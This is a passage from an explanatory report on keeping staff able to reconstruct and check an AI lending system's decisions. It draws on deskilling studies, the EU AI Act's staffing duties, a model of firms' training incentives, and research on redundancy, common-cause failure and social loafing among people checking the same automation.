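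Casner also concluded that pilots might keep these thinking skills better the more actively they followed what the automation was doing. A pilot who works out the next turn before the computer makes it gets some practice at navigating, whereas one who waits for a warning gets very little. The experiment did not follow pilots over time, so it doesn't show how many months either kind of skill lasts. Research from the 1970s on pilots returning after a break gives a rough idea. Well-learned control skills generally survived, but after only a few months pilots had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing calculations and keeping track of position.

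Office work has almost no equivalent of the pilot's hand skills. The closest case to the lending team may be a group of accountants described in 2018 by information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the accountants had used automated, non-AI accounting software for more than ten years, and when they lost it, they discovered that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This single case shows that such forgetting can happen in an office, but not how common it is or when it began.

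### Giving up sooner

Some of the effect appears too quickly to be forgetting. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, one group did 12 fraction problems with an AI chatbot that already had the answers, then lost it without warning and did three more alone. The other group did all 15 unaided. On the last three, the AI group solved 57% and the unaided group 74%.

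That gap was probably too big. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could reach three by asking the AI. In the second trial, they screened people beforehand, without AI, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%). In the third trial, on reading comprehension, it was 13 points (76% against 89%).

In the first trial, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the unaided group skipped 11%. That nine-point difference accounts for about half of the 17-point gap in problems solved, and wrong answers account for the rest. The split was similar in the other two trials, although the difference in skipping in the second could have been chance. Participants knew they would lose nothing by guessing wrong, so those who skipped had mostly decided not to try.

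People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, but the unaided group had more practice, which must explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers also change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even an hour. But a brief effect could still matter to someone who spends the morning approving the AI's decisions and then has to work through a disputed one by hand.

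Scores varied widely with how people used the chatbot. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the group that never had AI. The few who had ignored the chatbot solved 89%. The groups had scored about the same on the earlier test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the keener ones may simply have asked for fewer answers.

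### Learning a job that the AI already does

People who use AI for a task that is new to them risk finishing it without learning how to do it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two exercises using a Python library (a set of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

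The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the unaided group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the research. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer most needs when checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

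More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and they still learned less about the unfamiliar library when AI helped them. An experienced underwriter who moves into a new type of lending could have the same trouble as a new recruit.

As in the fractions trial, results varied with what people asked for. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and found six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking about the problem, and average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people left more of the thinking to the AI, and averages ranged from 24% to 39%. The individual averages are rough because only 26 people were spread over the six patterns, and again nobody assigned people to a pattern. But two separate experiments on different tasks had similar results.

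A longer experiment cited by Liu and colleagues found that high-school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced the harm but did not remove it. Some researchers in medical education now call this failure to learn "never-skilling." Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who hand a task to AI may never gain the basic skills needed to supervise it. They draw on earlier research and report no new measurements, but their warning describes the newer loan officers well.

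Work done with AI can look fine even as unaided skill fades. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that people can perform well because "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI". A manager who judges the newer officers by the quality of the decisions they send out will mostly be assessing the AI rather than the officers' own skill.

### Finding faults in work that someone else did

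Reconstruction also requires knowledge of the particular case, and people learn less about it when AI does the work. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional programmers. Each wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The experimenters then planted faults in all three programs and asked the participants to find them without outside help. The experimenters had not mentioned this task beforehand, so that participants would not study their code unusually closely.

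| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked faults that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The middle column can be read as good news for AI. Participants saved about ten minutes of programming with the chatbot and took only half a minute longer to look for faults. They missed one fault in five instead of about one in nine, but many managers would accept that on such small programs. Oertel and colleagues expect the drawbacks to be greater in large systems, which they did not test. Their chatbot was also weak by current standards, so participants may have done more of the thinking than they would with a better one.

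People who relied most on the chatbot understood their programs least. Oertel and colleagues found that participants took longer to find each fault when more of their finished program came from the AI or when they had pasted more of the task description into the chat, and longer still when they had done a lot of both. They also cite an experiment with 54 students in which those who built a website with an AI agent, which does more of the work by itself, remembered and understood much less of their code than those who used a chatbot.

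The right-hand column is the one that should concern the lender. A programmer who uses a chatbot at least writes the requests and puts the answers together. The loan officer who sent out the bakery's refusal did neither, and may have read nothing except the AI's paragraph of reasons. When the owner complains, the officer comes to the decision much as the participants came to the program they had never seen, which took them twice as long to search as their own and in which they missed a third of the faults. (The comparison is imperfect, as that program contained five faults and the others four.)

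People's ratings of their own understanding are only partly reliable. In the same experiment, programmers who rated their understanding higher found faults faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings said they understood their AI-written program as well as the one they wrote by hand, while the group as a whole did worse on the AI-written programs. A manager should therefore trust a report of poor understanding more readily than a report of good understanding.

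### What the lending team can expect

Reconstructing a decision is nearly all thinking, the kind of skill the pilots had trouble keeping. Staff should remember how to divide the bakery's cash by its repayments for longer, since that takes ordinary arithmetic and the 1.25 rule is written down. Deciding whether an insurance payment stands in for normal trade is more vulnerable because it depends on having judged many businesses and seen how they turned out. Nobody has measured how fast that kind of judgment fades, but the evidence gives little reason to think that three years without practice is safe.

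The two senior underwriters at least have a skill to recover. If their trouble is partly a loss of effort and attention, as the Polish doctors' may have been, a run of unaided cases could bring much of that skill back. If they have forgotten how to do the work, as the accountants had, recovery will take longer. The manager can't tell which from a single failed attempt at the insurer's letter, but could learn more by giving the underwriter ten old applications to decide and seeing whether the later ones go better. No study has tested this with underwriters, and Mori told Scientific American that there is so far "no established solution against deskilling".

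The three newer officers need teaching, and a refresher course designed for the underwriters would assume knowledge the officers never had. The experiments suggest starting with how the officers use the AI each day. An officer could decide an application before seeing the AI's answer, then ask it about any disagreement. Sánchez proposes the same order for doctors, as an idea that still needs testing. Deciding first takes extra time, so the lender might do it with one application in ten.

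That still leaves out making mistakes and having to correct them, which Shen and Tamkin think taught the unaided programmers most. The officers would have to decide some loans from start to finish, get a few wrong on paper and hear why from someone who knows. The map shows only one person at the lender who could tell them why on the harder questions, such as the bakery's insurance payment.

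## Choosing the decisions and the roles

The lender has one underwriter who can settle a case like the bakery's, and the AI makes far more decisions than one person could review. Adding reviewers to check every decision may not help much. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with a background in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often checked the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI was likely to make or to concentrate on borderline answers. The manager therefore has to choose which decisions people must be able to reconstruct, and then choose the people.

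### Five questions about a decision

The manager can ask five questions about each kind of decision the AI makes:

1. How much harm would a wrong decision do?
2. Can the team undo it?
3. How soon does somebody need an answer?
4. Who can expect a reason?
5. Could the team simply stop this work for a while?

The first two questions show whether the decision matters enough to bother with. Small harms count when there are many of them, and an AI can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. An error that costs 10,000 customers $50 each does as much financial damage as a single $500,000 error. Undoing a decision helps only if it happens in time. Michigan's unemployment agency cleared Grant Bauserman of fraud, but only after it had taken his tax refund.

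The answers to the other three questions show which ability the team needs. If someone can expect a reason, a member of the team must be able to explain the decision from the records. If the answer is due within hours, someone on the team must be able to check it, because there isn't time to wait for a supplier or a consultant. If the work can't stop, somebody must be able to do it without the AI.

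A team may have to stop using an AI system at a time it did not choose. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires organizations to suspend a system it classes as high-risk if using it may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A team that could not cope with a week's outage could not cope with such a suspension either.

The lending AI approves and refuses loans. Suppose it also asks applicants for missing documents and holds back the money on an approved loan if it suspects fraud. The team members who must be able to reconstruct the decision are quite different for each of these four decisions.

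| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can the lender undo it? | Answer needed within | Who can expect a reason | Could the work pause? | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a loan | A sound business loses its chance to grow | Usually, within a few weeks | Days or weeks | The applicant | For a few days | Explaining and checking, for any refusal that an applicant disputes |
| Approve a loan | The lender loses up to $150,000 and the borrower takes on debt it can't carry | Rarely, once the borrower has spent the money | Months or years, when repayments stop | Auditors and the lender's owners | For a few days | Explaining and checking, for early defaults and a sample of the rest |
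| Hold back money on suspicion of fraud | A business can't pay its staff | The hold, yes, but not the missed payday | Hours | The borrower | No, because the money stays frozen | Someone who can check the case the same day and release the money |
| Ask for a missing document | A short delay | Yes | Days | Hardly anyone | Yes | A log |

Approvals are easy to overlook because the people who receive them don't complain. The lender also has to consider how long to keep records of them. The AI Act requires organizations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. If a borrower defaults in the third year of a five-year loan, a lender that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have the records to reconstruct the approval.

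### Could another AI do the checking?

A manager might reasonably object that a second AI should check refusals instead of people. It could review every refusal in seconds, and it might well do better than an underwriter who is three years out of practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which people and AI working together often did worse than whichever was better alone, especially when that was the AI.

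The objection is right about questions that have an exact answer. In mathematics, an AI can now write a proof in a formal language, and an ordinary program can verify each step. Zhu and colleagues start from a collection of AI-generated mathematics, with supporting proof files, that OpenAI released in October 2026. Nobody has to rework a proof by hand once a proof checker has accepted it. The lender could use the same method to prove that its software divides cash by repayments correctly and never approves a loan below the 1.25 ratio. Asking an underwriter to repeat the division would then be a waste of time.

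But a proof of this kind shows only that a program meets its specification. Proving that MiDAS, the Michigan software, followed its logic trees would not have made its fraud findings more accurate. Similarly, the lender must define "cash" before a proof can show whether the bakery's insurance payment counts as cash.

A second AI can check looser questions, such as whether a payment looks unusual, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each AI misreads one insurance payment in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread the same payment about once in 400 times. But if all the mistakes happen because the lender's software labels insurance money as "other" before either AI sees it, both will misread the same one payment in 20. In this common-cause failure, the second check adds confidence without catching any mistakes. Two AIs might also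 share an error because they come from the same underlying model, learned from similar data or apply the same badly worded policy.

The lender can make shared errors less likely by using a different supplier for the second AI and giving it the original bank statements. To find out how well this works, it would have to test both systems on cases where it knows the right answer. Such cases are scarce for refusals, because a business that doesn't get a loan can't show whether it would have repaid. The lender would have to ask good underwriters to judge a sample instead, so it needs people who can judge loans even if it leaves the daily checking to machines. Those people must form their own view from the evidence, or they will share the AI's errors.

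Lin and colleagues argue that better AI won't remove the danger. Even if an AI were always right, people would still lose their understanding through lack of use, and rarer failures would make the loss harder to notice. They are probably right about the loss, but that doesn't show that an organization should pay to prevent it. A lender whose AI made one small mistake in a million loans could sensibly let its staff lose most of that understanding. The argument matters more where a rare failure would be ruinous, or where one mistake could affect every loan at once.

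### What understanding is for when the answer is right

Zhu and colleagues consider a task that AI does and verifies so reliably that human checking would add nothing. They list four purposes that understanding can serve.

The most familiar purpose is "effective action", which means using a result well, finding faults and fixing them. Much of this is unnecessary if the result is already reliable, although users still need to know its limits. "Reflective agency" means working out what to aim for. The lender might discover from its refusals that the 1.25 rule turns away seasonal businesses it would like to serve. A checker that tests only whether the AI followed the rule would miss this. "Collective governance" covers who has the authority to decide, who bears the burdens and who answers for the outcome. The last purpose, "epistemic value", is understanding for its own sake, as when someone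 studies an AI's proof out of curiosity.

The paper illustrates this with an imagined battery material. Automated tests have shown that it works within certain limits, but two explanations of how it degrades fit the data equally well. Operators can keep using the material without knowing which explanation is true, while scientists design a trial to tell them apart. The paper also evaluates its own designs on imagined cases, so it offers no evidence that they help anyone understand more. Its list is still useful because it shows that accuracy addresses only one of the reasons for keeping people who understand.

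It is less useful for deciding how much to spend. A lender can leave staff to follow their curiosity in their spare time, but it must give them working time to set lending policy and answer applicants. If checking became perfect, the lender would need fewer people to look for the AI's mistakes, but it would still need someone to tell the bakery's owner why it refused her and someone to ask whether the rule behind the refusal was a good one.

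### Three layers of oversight

The manager now has to decide who should be able to explain these decisions, who should check them and who should be able to do the work without the AI. Gaube and colleagues offer a way to divide the job. They argue that oversight often needs at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs, before they do harm. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient.
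- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns over days or weeks. A developer might notice that the AI is becoming less accurate and retrain it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist on retraining.

People in one layer can pass a problem to people in another. When the bakery complains, an underwriter may find that the AI misread the insurance payment. The data analyst can then search for other applicants with the same kind of payment, and the compliance officer can make sure the lender writes to them. Without the analyst, the lender would correct one refusal but keep making the same mistake.

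Reconstruction spans more than one layer. Like real-time oversight, it starts from one decision, but it happens afterwards and relies on records usually kept at the systemic layer. It therefore takes several roles, each needing a different mix of abilities.

Front-line operators, such as loan officers, are often the first people to see a decision. They need to recognize an odd case and have the power to hold it until someone else has reviewed it. They don't need to know how the model works, but they do need some experience judging cases. Subject experts need much more, because they have to reach their own conclusions from the original evidence and do the difficult work when the AI is unavailable.

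The system developer is the best person to explain what the AI did. Lin and colleagues think developers don't need to remember the details of a programming language if they understand how the program is meant to fit together and how it might fail. But many organizations buy their AI, so the developer works for someone else. These organizations need an employee who can demand the right records from the supplier and test them. Nobody in Houston could do this with the teachers' scores.

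A compliance officer must understand the developer's explanation well enough to tell whether it answers the complaint, but doesn't have to write the explanation. The manager needs the authority to reverse the decision and enough subject knowledge to choose between the expert and the AI when they disagree. A manager who can't follow the expert's reasoning has little except the AI's track record to base that choice on, and will tend to side with the AI.

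Gaube and colleagues stress that one person can fill several of these roles. They also found a danger in giving two people the same role. In their case of an AI used in hiring, two official overseers could each leave a problem to the other unless somebody defined their duties more clearly.

Their framework also suggests asking whether each person can get the information, would notice the important part, would interpret it correctly and could then act. The agency's witness in Kristen Mendyk's case had the information but misinterpreted it. The researchers tried the framework on paper in four fields, and it helped them spot gaps in who was responsible for what. They didn't test whether organizations that use it catch more errors.

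### What European rules require of staff

The AI Act divides responsibility between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organization that uses it. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, describes Article 14 as a design requirement that people be able to oversee the system while it is running. Article 26 covers staffing and, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

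The Act doesn't specify how much competence is necessary or divide it between roles. The next paragraph of the article, printed in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, leaves the organization free to arrange its own resources for oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organization chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but it isn't reliable evidence of competence.

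These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on July 27. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems that serve as safety components in regulated products. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change Articles 14 and 26, but they rewrote the Act's general duty to support "AI literacy" among staff. It now states that employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

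Euronews (2025) lists assessing loan applications as a high-risk use. If that is correct, a stand-alone lending system would fall under the 2027 date, though loans to companies may not count. IAPP says that whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose and how the organization actually uses it, and advises writing down the reasoning and having someone approve it.

EU rules on algorithmic trading are older and more specific about who must know what. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016) covers investment firms that use algorithms to trade. Compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work and stay in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. The firm must also employ enough people with technical knowledge of its systems, monitoring and testing, trading strategies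 and legal obligations. It must specify the skills they need, keep their training up to date and evaluate them regularly.

A general understanding is the minimum for compliance staff. Those responsible for the risk and compliance side of algorithmic trading must also know enough about trading strategies to do the job, be able to follow up automatic alerts, and have the authority to challenge the traders. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting the rules and must have enough knowledge and documentation to do so. It must also record each important change to the software, including who made it and who approved it.

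A lender would do better to copy the trading rules than the AI Act's single list of qualities. The trading rules allow a compliance officer and an engineer to understand the system to different depths, but require them to stay in contact. The rules are also meant to reduce a firm's dependence on any one person or unit. If similar rules had applied in Houston, the school district could not have left all knowledge of the calculation with SAS. But none of these staffing rules requires anyone to show that they can rework a single decision without the system, so a lender could meet them all and still be unable to reconstruct the bakery's refusal.

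### Which workers a firm would choose to train

The rules let employers choose the people, but employers may have a financial interest in choosing the wrong ones. Singh and colleagues explore this with a mathematical model of a firm whose AI usually outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. In each of two periods, the firm chooses how much of the work to route through a worker, which they call engagement.

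Let *s* be the share of a standard workload that the worker can complete correctly alone, and α the share that the AI completes when it is working. The firm sets engagement, *h*, between 0 and 1. The AI fails with probability π, and δ is the worker's influence on the result when the AI is working. Output is then:

- if the AI works: α + δ*h*(*s* − α)
- if the AI fails: *s*

When the worker is less capable than the AI, *s* − α is negative, so engagement reduces today's output. What the firm gets in return is skill. With φ as the rate of learning and γ as the rate of forgetting, the worker's skill in the next period is:

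*s* + (1 − π)[*h*(φπ + γ) − γ](α − *s*)

The paper's example sets α at 0.5, π at 0.45, φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3. With these values, a worker with a skill of 0.20 rises to about 0.24 with full engagement and falls to 0.15 with none. A worker who starts at 0.40 rises to 0.41 or falls to 0.38.

If neither worker can leave, the firm wants their skill only as a fallback for when the AI fails. It aims for a target skill level, about 0.25 with the example's figures for revenue and pay. The weaker worker can't quite reach the target even with full engagement, so the firm engages that worker as much as possible. The stronger worker will still be well above it after a period without engagement, so the firm provides none. In general, a firm that wants only a fallback gives the most practice to its least-skilled workers and lets the skills of its best workers decline.

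The target exists because of how pay rises with skill. More skill helps the firm in the second period only if the AI fails, but the firm pays for it either way. Singh and colleagues assume that each extra bit of skill adds more to a worker's wage than the last, so beyond some point extra skill costs more than it is worth. They also give a second reason, that weaker workers gain more skill from the same engagement. In their equations, though, engaging a weaker worker also loses proportionally more output, which cancels this advantage. So if pay rose by the same amount with every step in skill, the firm would have no reason to treat weaker and stronger workers differently.

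When workers can leave, firms may give the most engagement to the best of the workers who are still below the AI's level, which reverses the earlier pattern. In the model, a second, identical firm pays the same wages, so the two firms compete by offering jobs that build skill. Engaging a strong worker loses little output, because that worker is already close to the AI's level, and the extra skill is worth more in future pay.

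This reversal happens only if workers care enough about learning to change jobs for it. If they don't, firms can invest less than a firm whose workers can't leave, because some of the skill they pay for will go to a competitor. In one of the paper's examples, one firm trains its workers while the other waits to recruit them, and the recruiting firm makes slightly more money. The clearest case of the reversal comes in the model's last period, when the firm has no future failures to prepare for. In a real firm, the need for a fallback and the need to keep good staff would constantly conflict.

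The model has no data behind it, and several of its assumptions fit the lending team badly:

- **Every worker of interest is worse than the AI.** A senior underwriter may be better than the AI at odd cases such as the bakery's, and then involving one improves the decision straight away. The model also assumes that workers at or above the AI's level keep their skill without practice, which few managers should count on.
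- **Workers don't affect one another.** Letting the best worker decline costs the firm only that worker's output. At the lender, the best underwriter is also the only person who can teach the others to judge hard cases.
- **The firm knows when the AI has failed.** In the model, the worker then takes over. Nobody at the lender knew that the bakery's refusal might be wrong until the owner complained, and the AI went on deciding other loans in the meantime.
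- **People learn most from an AI that is right some of the time and wrong some of the time.** They need to see it work and also to practice without it.

If the last assumption is roughly right, practice becomes harder to get from ordinary work as the AI improves. With the example's rates of learning and forgetting, a worker needs to take part in 57% of the work to maintain their skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates. Workers could also get the missing experience by practicing on old cases without the AI.

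The model is mainly useful to the lender as a warning about budgets. If the lender pays for practice only to get through outages, the cheapest plan is to train the three newer officers to handle ordinary loans and let the senior underwriters' skill slip. That might keep the office running for a week, but nobody would be able to settle the bakery's complaint. The senior underwriters need regular practice on disputed and unusual cases, and may be more likely to stay if they get it.

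### Roles for the lending team

The following table shows what each of the twelve people should be able to do. It doesn't cover how many people should share each ability, and it leaves out the independent model validators a larger lender might employ.

| Who | Layer | Explaining a past decision | Checking a decision | Doing the work without the AI | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five loan officers | Real-time | Find the applicant's file | Spot an odd case and pass it on | Ordinary loans | Hold a decision letter |
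| Two senior underwriters | Real-time and systemic | Identify the facts that should have mattered | **Reach a separate conclusion from the original evidence** | **All loans, including difficult ones** | Ask for new evidence and recommend a reversal |
| Data analyst | Systemic | **Rerun the old version and show what changes the result** | Check the calculation and look for similar cases | None | Demand records and definitions from the supplier |
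| Systems specialist | Systemic | **Retrieve the inputs and model version from that day** | None | Keep files and policies within reach during an outage | Preserve records and switch off the AI when told to |
| Compliance officer | Compliance | Follow the explanation and judge whether it is adequate | Make sure that someone has done it | None | Challenge the manager and insist on corrections |
| Complaints handler | Compliance | Put the explanation into plain words | Collect the applicant's evidence | None | Open a case and set a deadline |
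| Manager | All three | Follow the explanation | Choose between the underwriter's view and the AI's | Decide which loans come first | Reverse a decision, commit money and suspend the AI |

The bold entries are the ones needed to handle the bakery's complaint, apart from the manager's power to reverse the refusal. They belong to three jobs, and the lender still has to close the gaps its knowledge map revealed. The three newer loan officers also can't yet do the ordinary loans in their row. Until they can, an outage would leave those loans to the two long-serving officers and the senior underwriters, who would also have the disputed cases to handle.

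## How many people are enough

The lender has decided what each of its twelve people should be able to do, but it must also decide how many should be able to do the same thing. Only one underwriter can now judge the bakery's insurance payment. Training all twelve people would take a lot of working time, and most would rarely use what they learned. A second or third checker can also add less than a manager expects, and might even make matters worse.

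### Landau's case for duplication

In a 1969 paper on duplication in government, the political scientist Martin Landau argued against treating overlapping jobs as waste, as managers often do. He opened with a pilot who had landed an airliner with a faulty rudder by using other features of the aircraft. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this redundancy made it reliable and adaptable.

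He also had a mathematical argument, which he took from John von Neumann. In the passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), the chance of failure falls exponentially as redundancy increases, so a few spare parts can buy a lot of reliability. Suppose each of *n* people is available and able to do a job with probability *p*, regardless of the others. They all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them can do it is:

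1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.7, one person gives 70%, two give 91%, three give 97.3% and four give 99.2%. The second person adds 21 percentage points and the fifth only about half a point.

Landau also wrote that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). If the lender's one capable underwriter is wrong about the insurance payment, nobody else on the team can tell.

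Absences and mistakes require different calculations. When an underwriter is on holiday, everyone knows it and the complaint goes to another one. When two underwriters disagree, the team doesn't know which of them is right. Suppose each judges a hard yes-or-no case correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 18% of cases and both be wrong in 1%. The second underwriter therefore exposes most of the first one's errors but doesn't settle them. A third can break the tie, and a majority of the three will be right 97.2% of the time. The formula for absences gives 99.9% for three such people, but that is the chance that at least one of them is right, which is little help if the other two outvote her.

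In a later paper, *The Arrogance of Optimism*, Landau and Chisholm called efficiency "the most pernicious doctrine ever laid on the public administration". A lender can't be that relaxed about cost, because each employee who needs to stay in practice must spend time on cases the AI has already decided.

### Sagan's reply

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might make the sites less secure. Norman (2004) summarizes Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*.

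In a common-cause failure, one event disables every backup. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic lines so that it could survive losing one, but all three ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident that destroyed that part cut all of them.

Sagan also expected shirking, which psychologists call social loafing, where people put in less effort because they share responsibility. Norman suspects this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, yet it crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. The crash shows that even a large number of reviewers can miss an error, though it doesn't show that ten would have done better.

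The remaining reason is overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel protected. The lender would be overcompensating if it raised the AI's $150,000 limit because more of its staff could now check the decisions. Norman himself adds that dedicated workers get around any safeguard that stops them from finishing their work. If the lender required a second underwriter's signature on every refusal, busy underwriters would probably soon sign without reading.

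Common-cause failure is the easiest of these to add to the formula. Suppose there is some chance that a single cause disables everyone at once, whatever their individual abilities. The table again uses 0.7 for each person.

| People | No shared cause | 2% chance of a shared cause | 10% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 68.6% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 89.2% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 95.4% | 87.6% |
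| 4 | 99.2% | 97.2% | 89.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 97.8% | 89.8% |

With a 10% chance of a shared cause, a fifth person raises the figure from 89.3% to 89.8%, and adding more people can't raise it above 90%. If the lender cut that chance to 2%, two people would do about as well as four do at 10%.

These percentages are invented, but shared causes can easily outweigh individual ones. A reactor safety report held by NIST, the US standards agency, cites earlier results in which the duplicate channels of a typical nuclear plant's protection system were orders of magnitude more likely to fail together from a common cause than by coincidence. At the lender, the shared cause could be an outage that locks everyone out of the files, a supplier that refuses to explain its codes, or the senior underwriters' three years without practice.

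### Checkers who repeat each other's mistakes

Two checkers can also share a weakness that leaves both able to work but makes them miss some of the same errors. Engineers in human reliability analysis, the field that estimates how often people make mistakes, describe this with five levels of dependence. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out these levels in a 1980 draft handbook for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

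Let *k* be the share of errors that the second checker would miss when working independently. The formulas below give the share of the first checker's misses that the second will also miss. They are shown as printed in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026). In the last two columns, each checker misses 10% of errors when working independently, so the first misses 100 of every 1,000 errors.

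| Dependence | Formula | Share of those 100 that the second also misses | Errors in 1,000 that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *k* | 10% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 14.5% | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 22.9% | 22.9 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

Adding people compensates poorly for dependence between checkers. If a third checker depends on the second as heavily as the second does on the first, about 30 errors in 1,000 still get past all three, while two independent checkers would let through only 10.

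Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. A man adds up a column of figures from top to bottom, then checks it by adding from top to bottom again. Dependence is high because he is likely to repeat any mistake. If he adds upward the second time, dependence is low, though a badly written 3 may still look like an 8 in both directions. If he waits a day and starts afresh, his two attempts at the arithmetic are practically independent. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it the same way the next day. And if he gives a tax firm a believable but wrong record of his expenses, the firm's calculations depend completely on his error.

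The bakery's refusal could involve all of these. A second underwriter who redoes the division will catch an arithmetic error. One who shares the first underwriter's view of what counts as cash will probably repeat a mistake about the insurance payment, however carefully they both work. One who sees only the AI's summary of the accounts can't notice what the summary leaves out.

According to the handbook, dependence generally rises when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when the people doing them are alike in status, training and responsibility. The handbook describes complete independence as "most unusual" when one person checks another's work.

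Yang and Park point out that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the numbers in the formulas and recommended revising them, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Using data from students who ran a simulated reactor startup, Yang and Park estimated the dependence between eight pairs of actions. On a scale where the handbook's "low" is 5% and its "high" is 50%, the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%. The estimates are probably too high, because each pair had failed together at least once, and no estimate rests on more than two such failures. The data also describe one person doing two things rather than one person checking another. A manager can use the handbook's levels to compare two ways of arranging a check, but they are not reliable for predicting how many errors will get through.

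### Two people watching the same machine

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have tested whether people check an automated system less carefully when someone else is also checking it. In most of their experiments, participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They did some tasks alone and also monitored an automated process, whose conclusions they could verify by opening the raw data.

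In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) divided 46 participants into three groups. One group worked alone, one believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same process, and one had a crewmate but also expected feedback afterwards on their individual monitoring. Participants who had a crewmate and expected no individual feedback checked significantly less than the other groups and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure, but expecting feedback reduced this effect.

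Even if each person checks less when working with a partner, a pair could still check more between them than one person alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested this in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, with 36 participants and 144 opportunities to check the automation. People working alone made 112.3 full checks on average, and people who thought they had a partner made 84.6. At least one member of each pair checked on 125.0 occasions on average, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. The study was too small for that result to prove that the second person added nothing. But if both members had checked as often as people did alone, and at random, they would have covered about 137 occasions between them. Loafing therefore seems to have cancelled about half of the extra coverage the second person should have provided. Over the 48 minutes, people working alone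 came to check slightly more, and people with partners slightly less.

The automation in that study never failed, so there were no failures to miss. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) counted missed failures in two later experiments. People who shared the monitoring and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When people expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as those working alone, and pairs did better than single people.

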